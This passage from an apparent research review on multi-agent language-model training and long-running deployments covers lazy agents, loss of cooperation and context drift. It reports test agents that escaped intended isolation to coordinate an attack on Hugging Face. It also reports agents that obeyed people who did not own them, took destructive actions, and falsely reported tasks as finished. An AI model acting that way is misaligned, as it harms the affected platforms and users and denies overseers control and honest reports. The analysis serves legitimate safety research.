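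Limiting each agent's KL divergence from its starting policy also allows the joint policy to change more in a larger team. If agents respond independently to their own prompts, the team's KL divergence is the sum of the individual divergences. When each agent's divergence is 0.02, one agent's policy can differ from its starting policy by at most 0.1 in total variation, while the joint policy of four agents can differ by at most 0.2.

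*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that training with automatically checked rewards can't limit changes in a model's language without also limiting its expected reward. Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero so that their agents could move further from the starting model. Pu and colleagues, however, got better results with a small penalty. This is consistent with the proof, because a penalty can restrict the best possible policy and still help training reach a better policy than it would without the penalty.

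### Agents that stop contributing

A trained team can end up relying on one agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, an earlier method in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Both agents share weights. To measure an agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed.

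In a run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. The agent often left its messages blank or repeated the planner's. After 150 steps, the team's reward collapsed to zero.

Zhang and colleagues blame laziness on the way ReMA divides each conversation's loss by its number of turns. Each turn in a successful two-turn conversation gets three times as much weight as one in a successful six-turn conversation. This favours short conversations, in which one agent often contributes little. But the division also penalises short failed conversations more than long ones, although Zhang and colleagues claim that it penalises them less. It therefore encourages laziness only if enough of the short conversations succeed.

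Their method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division, rewards messages that influence the next step, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. Both agents' influence grew during training, and the reward didn't collapse. On seven maths benchmarks, the team averaged 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single model trained with GRPO. In a separate test, restoring the division lowered scores on all four benchmarks, so the division probably contributed to the problem. The experiments don't show whether laziness alone caused ReMA's collapse.

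Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, found that a team can also learn to exclude a useful agent. In their question-answering team, a verifier decided whether to search for more information, a search agent ran the searches, and a third agent wrote the answer. When each agent had its own seven-billion-parameter model, the team learned under ordinary GRPO to stop searching altogether. It averaged 28.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for a single trained model.

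They trace this to using the same average reward for every agent, even though some take part in only certain conversations. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of rewards over all conversations, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ the same quantities over agent $k$'s messages. Leaving aside a correction term, ordinary GRPO multiplies the average squared size of the agent's gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

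Suppose nine of ten conversations succeed. The search agent takes part in only two of the ten, sending one message in each, and one of those two fails. Then $\mu = 0.9$, $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, $\mu_k = 0.5$ and $\sigma_k^2 = 0.25$, so the factor is about 4.6. The resulting large updates may make the search agent less useful, and the verifier may then learn to stop calling it.

Feng and colleagues calculate a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent, which reduces this factor to 1. With this change, the same team of agents averaged 43.8%. The severe failure occurred in only one of four search set-ups. In the others, which used smaller models, shared weights or both, the new method improved scores by at most 2.4 percentage points.

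Even a team with a good reward may have an inactive member. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, one agent in an Overcooked team waited in 72% of its decisions. In CleanUp, agents developed separate roles, but these roles disappeared when the agents shared their trainable weights.

### Specialised roles and private codes

Other jointly trained teams have kept or developed distinct roles. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a trained team's score fell from 96.0 to 6.0 when the researchers swapped the two agents' roles. The agents had specialised, which also made them hard to replace. *NeuroMAS* (2026) found that agents without assigned roles learned different functions, such as correcting or filtering earlier messages.

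Agents with separate weights can specialise more easily over time. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one agent to search for information and another to write answers. Agents with shared weights did slightly better at first, but those with separate weights overtook them and kept extending their lead. Sharing weights may help agents learn common skills early on, but hold them back later when their roles require different behaviour.

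There is less direct evidence that joint training creates private codes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* found that copies of the same model became less able to understand one another after separate training runs on an unfamiliar task. The copies were not trained as a team, but the result suggests that replacing one trained agent with another could disrupt communication. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents' messages became less like ordinary English over repeated rounds when the agents were under time pressure and could review each round afterwards. Accumulated context can cause such changes even when the weights are frozen.

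### Falling cooperation when each agent has its own reward

Cooperation declines most clearly in games where each model maximises its own reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models from several families in self-play with a multi-agent version of GRPO. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them initially earned more than they would have by playing greedily, but training moved them towards greedy play.

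In another game, agents honestly told each other what they held but still proposed to keep all the coins for themselves. These results fit the behaviour of the simpler self-interested learners described earlier. Opponent shaping is one possible remedy. A KL penalty might slow the decline by keeping the models close to their original behaviour, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to exploit a partner.

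The models' initial cooperation came from their earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show how long cooperation lasts once a team has learned it through a shared reward.

### Most training runs are too short

Current experiments are too short to show whether cooperation between language models remains stable over long training. *DecArena* (2026), which tests large teams without a central controller, uses 20 rounds of GRPO by default. Feng and colleagues' training curves cover about 200 steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward collapsed after step 100, so a run that ended at that step would have missed it.

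Liu and colleagues' runs are longer, at up to 2,000 steps, but their tasks involve only one or a few turns. The number of updates is also an inconsistent measure of experience, because each CANOPY update used 2,880 attempts averaging more than 40 turns.

Computing time is an obvious obstacle to long training runs. CANOPY's 90 steps took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors, so 1,000 steps at the same rate would take about 19 days. To test stability properly, researchers would need to keep training a team that already cooperates, as Hao and colleagues did with small agents in CleanUp-lite, and measure each agent's contribution as well as the team's score.

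## From benchmarks to open deployments with tools

Almost all the experiments described so far used benchmarks, where researchers decide what the agents can do, who their partners are and when an episode ends. Language-model agents now also work in open settings, where they send emails, edit files and run programs for weeks at a time. A team's behaviour there can change even if nobody updates the agents' weights.

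### What benchmarks leave out

The table compares a typical benchmark with an open deployment, though few real cases have every feature in either column.

| Feature | Typical benchmark | Open deployment | Conclusion this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Every episode starts afresh | Files, messages and memory carry over | A high success rate per episode means reliable work over many episodes |
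| Known tasks | Agents receive a task label, as in MEAL | Agents must work out what the task is and when it has changed | PackNet and online EWC will preserve old skills |
| Fixed membership | The same agents train and act together | Agents and models come and go | A good self-play score means good teamwork |
| Shared reward | All agents receive the same score | Agents may serve different people or receive no score | Agents have no reason to exploit one another |
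| Bounded actions | A short list, such as six moves in Overcooked | Any command the computer accepts | Training has exposed the team to most of its possible mistakes |
| Lasting side effects | Damage ends with the episode | Deleted files and sent emails can't always be recovered | A team that recovers from errors in tests will recover in use |
| Length of tests | A fixed number of steps or updates | Weeks or months | Cooperation at the end of a test will last |

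Resets between episodes hide the damage that persistent faults do. Suppose a team makes a wrong entry in its shared notes in 2% of episodes, and the entry makes that episode and every later one fail until someone removes it. If researchers wipe the notes after each episode, the team succeeds 98% of the time. If they never wipe them and nobody corrects the entry, the team succeeds in only 42.5 of its first 100 episodes on average. If somebody corrects each wrong entry after five failed episodes, the long-run success rate is about 91%. A benchmark that wipes the notes after each episode gives a score of 98% in all three cases, so the score doesn't predict how a deployed team will do.

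Hu and colleagues point out that centralised training usually assumes a fixed set of agents, and that the resulting teams often struggle when this set changes. Self-play agents in *OvercookedV2* had the same problem with new partners. Methods that divide a shared value among the agents, such as QMIX, also need major changes before they suit agents with separate rewards. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have to cooperate on a delivery even though one is rewarded for a lower price and the other for a higher one.

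Tools also make mistakes more harmful. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a 2026 survey, notes that an agent that calls the wrong service or edits the wrong file can do irreversible damage, unlike one that only writes a false sentence. The survey also lists network timeouts, altered interfaces and permission errors among the problems that add up over long sequences of actions.

Some features of open deployments make cooperation easier than it is in benchmarks. An agent that uses language can ask a new partner what it is doing, which an agent in Overcooked can't. Lasting memory can help it recognise a partner it has worked with before, and a person can step in when something goes wrong. A deployed team can therefore cooperate better than its benchmark results suggest, as well as worse.

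### Changes in behaviour without learning

A language model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the model's entire input at step $t$. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, any notes it has retrieved and tool results. In a deployed team, $\theta$ may stay fixed for months while $x_t$ changes constantly.

Accumulated context can reinforce itself, because an agent's past actions become part of its input. Suppose an agent skips a safety check 2% of the time when its log is empty, and that its log adds 0.9 times the share of checks it has skipped so far. The share $s$ then settles where

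$$s=0.02+0.9s$$

which gives $s = 0.2$. The agent now skips one check in five, although its weights haven't changed. If the developer clears the log, the rate returns to 2%, at least at first.

Real agents also do worse as their context grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a benchmark in which software agents' performance fell faster and faster as conversations grew longer. The agents reread files, repeated tool calls that had already failed and wrote redundant summaries, which left less room in their context for useful information.

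Memory can also make copies of the same model behave differently. For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers placed each of thirteen copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 alone on an identical simulated island. Every hour for 30 hours, they reset the island and the agent's session but kept its notes and programs. The copies took up different activities. Chance can make any two runs differ within an hour, but only the saved notes and programs could carry those differences into the next hour. In a team with shared memory, one agent's mistaken note can mislead all the others.

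The information that agents store can also become outdated. *Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a planning agent used a budget figure that had been replaced 12 turns earlier. Meanwhile, the memory agent began answering users directly, which wasn't its job.

Tool changes and model replacements are usually sudden, so they are a form of distribution shift rather than drift. An agent may misread a tool's results after an update changes their format. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns can break agents that otherwise work correctly. For example, an agent that keeps its notes in temporary storage loses them when the hosting platform replaces that storage. A new model may inherit its predecessor's notes but interpret them differently.

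Developers can separate these changes from drift through weight updates by swapping saved weights and memory while keeping the tools the same. Suppose the agents used to check each other's work but no longer do. The developers run the current weights with the old memory, then the old weights with the current memory. If checking returns only with the old memory, the change in memory caused the failure. If it returns only with the old weights, training did. If it returns in both tests, the failure required both changes, and if it returns in neither, either change was enough to cause it. The developers can't run the full comparison if the model's provider has withdrawn the old version.

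### Drift in simulated workflows

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. These figures come from 847 simulated office, finance and compliance workflows. Rath modelled the workflows on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than following deployed teams.

Rath compares each workflow with its own first 20 interactions, using an index in which 1 means perfect stability. The index combines 12 measures, including how similar the answers are, which tools the agents choose and how often the agents agree. Some of these measures would also fall if the agents found a better way to work.

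The figure of 73 depends heavily on the threshold. It marks the point where the index falls below 0.85, but the paper's stated rule for detecting drift requires three consecutive readings below 0.75. Over the first 100 interactions, the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, from a typical starting value of 0.94, it would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119.

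Rath also reports that drifting workflows succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Part of this difference comes from how drift is defined, because the index used to classify workflows as drifting or stable already includes new kinds of error and how often people had to intervene.

The simulated remedies have a similar problem. After 200 interactions, the index was 0.67 without a remedy, 0.81 when a summariser regularly compressed the history, and 0.84 when the system avoided or reset unstable agents. Adding examples of early behaviour to the prompts gave 0.86, and all three remedies together gave 0.89. Early examples naturally keep agents close to their early behaviour, which is what much of the index measures. All the remedies are worth testing on real teams, but the simulation is not a reason to reset a real team after 73 interactions.

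### Drift in ten-agent conversations

Pramanik and colleagues generated 200 conversations, each between ten agents running Qwen3-8B, and labelled 14,832 turns. Three larger models judged whether each agent had left its task, exceeded its role or used outdated information, and the majority vote decided the label. The paper describes every conversation as longer than 100 turns, but 14,832 turns across 200 conversations is an average of about 74.

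The three kinds of failure often occurred together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.78. Pramanik and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states, the activations inside its network, with directions they derived from descriptions of the task, role and current state. The average similarity was 0.81 in normal turns and 0.43 in turns with a failure. They suggest that all three kinds of failure happen because the hidden state moves away from these directions.

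Correlated failures can also come from confusing input. Suppose one turn in five contains a confusing message, and each kind of failure independently has a 90% chance of occurring after such a message and a 3% chance otherwise. The correlation between any two kinds would then be about 0.75, even though neither causes the other. The hidden state may also change because the message is confusing, without causing the failure.

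The labels can also create some of the correlation. An agent that follows last week's instructions has both left its current task and used outdated information, so one mistake can count as two failures. People who checked 200 turns agreed with the models' majority label on 89.5% of them. That makes careless labelling less likely, but the people used the same overlapping definitions, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from those definitions.

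Pramanik and colleagues found that 87% of failures came within two turns of the similarity score falling below 0.55. This timing doesn't settle the question either, because an earlier confusing message could have caused both the drop in the score and the failure. The 87% figure also doesn't show how often the score fell below 0.55 without a failure following.

They then tested an intervention called ATLAS, which changes the hidden state $h$ while the model is writing:

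$$\tilde h=(I+\alpha K)\,h$$

The matrix $K$ gives weight to directions that match descriptions of the agent's task, role and current state. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the part of $h$ along a direction with weight 1 grows by 15%, while any part unrelated to the three descriptions stays the same. The description of the current state changes as the conversation continues, and older information gradually loses influence.

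The main test used 2,400 questions about long group conversations. The table shows average scores over three runs, with twelve agents in every team.

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.6 |
| Best competing team method | 49.3 |
| Full ATLAS | 54.1 |
| ATLAS without steering | 52.1 |
| ATLAS with its state description frozen at the start | 48.9 |
| ATLAS steering in random directions | 47.8 |

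ATLAS beat the best competing method by 4.8 points, but removing the steering lowered its score by only 2.0 points, so most of its advantage remained without any change to the hidden states. Random steering scored below no steering, so the gap between random and correct steering overstates the benefit of the correct directions. Freezing the state description also scored below no steering, which suggests that steering an agent with outdated information is harmful.

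In another test, deleting the task, role and state directions from the hidden states lowered the score by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for deleting random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses the deleted directions to answer the questions, but it doesn't show that agents begin to drift because their hidden states move away from those directions. Pramanik and colleagues treat the shared cause as a hypothesis. A stronger test would introduce one fault at a time, for example by giving an agent an outdated budget but a clear role, and check whether the other failures followed.

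### Coordination that nobody planned

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over about five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

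The incident shows that designers may not know in advance which agents will end up working together, but it is not an example of learned cooperation decaying. The coordination arose within a few days and wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended. METR studied only agents that had used the main message board, so it can't tell from its data why many others in the same tests never joined. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warn that those agents were often unreliable.

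### Trials that last for weeks

Longer trials give a better view of how agents behave with real tools. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a project in which each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a group chat with the others. Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents also keep memory files.

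In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, persistent memory and control of a computer. Some of the researchers tried to make the agents fail. According to the review *Conversable Complexity* (2026), there were six agents, each on its own virtual machine.

Emergence World is a simulation in which agents from different companies live and govern together. Angelo (2026) reported the results in *Fortune*. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers.

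| Trial | Duration | Failures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Nine months, at two to four hours per weekday | One agent emptied an inbox by archiving every email | Different models and goals over time |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Two weeks | Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, took destructive actions and spread unsafe practices | Ordinary and hostile use, in eleven case studies |
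| Emergence World, as reported by Angelo | 15 days planned for each world | The Grok world died out within four days | Four worlds with one model each, and one mixed world |
| *When Errors Become Narratives* | Continuous since March 2026 | Faults went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days | One system followed over time |

None of these trials isolates the loss of cooperation over time. The AI Village ran for perhaps 400 to 800 hours over nine months, and its agents received a new goal every one to four weeks. The project has hosted 19 models, so a difference between early and late months could come from the goal, the models or the agents' memory. *Agents of Chaos* was designed to find weaknesses, so its case studies show what can go wrong but not how often.

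*EMERGENCE WORLD* allows a clearer comparison, because its developer, Emergence AI, gave every world the same roles and starting conditions. The paper argues that short tests can't reveal slow drift or the influence of one company's model on another's. That is a reasonable argument for long trials, but an experiment with one world for each model can't separate the model's influence from chance, because a few early accidents might have decided the outcome.

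The personal assistant is a set of scheduled jobs rather than a cooperating team, but its failures matter for teams too. It had 4,286 unit tests, but none ran on the connections between components, where the longest-lasting faults were. In the most dangerous cases, a language model turned an error into a plausible report for the user. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* also reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. If agents in a team rely on such reports, they may build on work that was never done.

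*ReLiveGym* (2026) offers more control by replaying weeks of real events, so researchers can run different agents through the same period. In one run, an agent based on Claude Haiku produced its daily digest normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. It would have looked reliable in a one-week test. Feedback during the run prevented some failures. Because this was an individual agent, its long sleep was a failure to follow instructions, not a failure of teamwork.

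### An evaluation with the missing controls

A better evaluation would give a team a standing job, such as maintaining a program and answering its users' requests, for eight weeks. The team would work in a sandbox, a closed environment with copies of the usual tools and services, where files, messages and notes would carry over from day to day. The researchers would save the complete state every night so they could later swap weights and memory as described above.

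Each day, the researchers would also copy the team, give the copy a fixed set of short joint tasks, and then discard it, so that the tests left nothing in the working team's memory. They would score file contents and tool-call records, not the agents' own reports. As in Hao and colleagues' work on CleanUp-lite, they could count cooperation as lost after five failed tests in a row. Blocking individual messages would show whether each agent still contributed.

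Replaced partners and altered tools need separate tests. In half of the runs, the researchers would replace one partner on a randomly chosen day. They would change the format of one tool's output, but not what the tool does, in half of the runs with a replacement and half of those without. Some replacement partners should be fresh copies of the same model, and others should use a different model. If both kinds disrupt the team equally, the likely cause is the loss of the old partner's memory. If only the different model disrupts the team, its habits probably don't fit the team's conventions.

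A second group of teams would have their memory cleared every week, and a third would keep training. Comparing both groups with the frozen teams that keep their memory would separate the effects of accumulated context from those of learning.

A single agent should do the same job with the same tools and the same total computing budget. Pramanik and colleagues' single agent used about 28,400 tokens per episode, compared with 96,800 for the full ATLAS team, so part of the team's advantage may have come from doing more computation. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the team's scores at the start and end, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the single agent's. The extra decline in the team is

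$$D=(T_0-T_1)-(S_0-S_1)$$

If the team falls from 80 to 60 and the single agent from 75 to 60, then $D$ is only 5. The single agent, which has no partners, declines by 15, or three-quarters of the team's decline of 20.

Researchers need to repeat runs with different random seeds, because a few successes are weak evidence about rare failures. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Twenty such runs lower that limit to 14%. If half the teams fail in one condition and a fifth fail in another, researchers would need about 39 runs of each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because each run takes eight weeks, they may have to start with small models and faster simulated time.

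People should label a sample of failures without knowing which condition each run came from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses 184 failed runs in which people had identified the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Human labels like these would be a useful check on model judges, but the sample should also include successful runs. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a supposed warning sign is just as common in teams that go on to succeed.

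Even a good sandbox can't reproduce every outside company, user and website that a deployed team might affect. Developers could therefore run the same daily tests on copies of deployed teams, with outgoing emails, payments and other external actions switched off.
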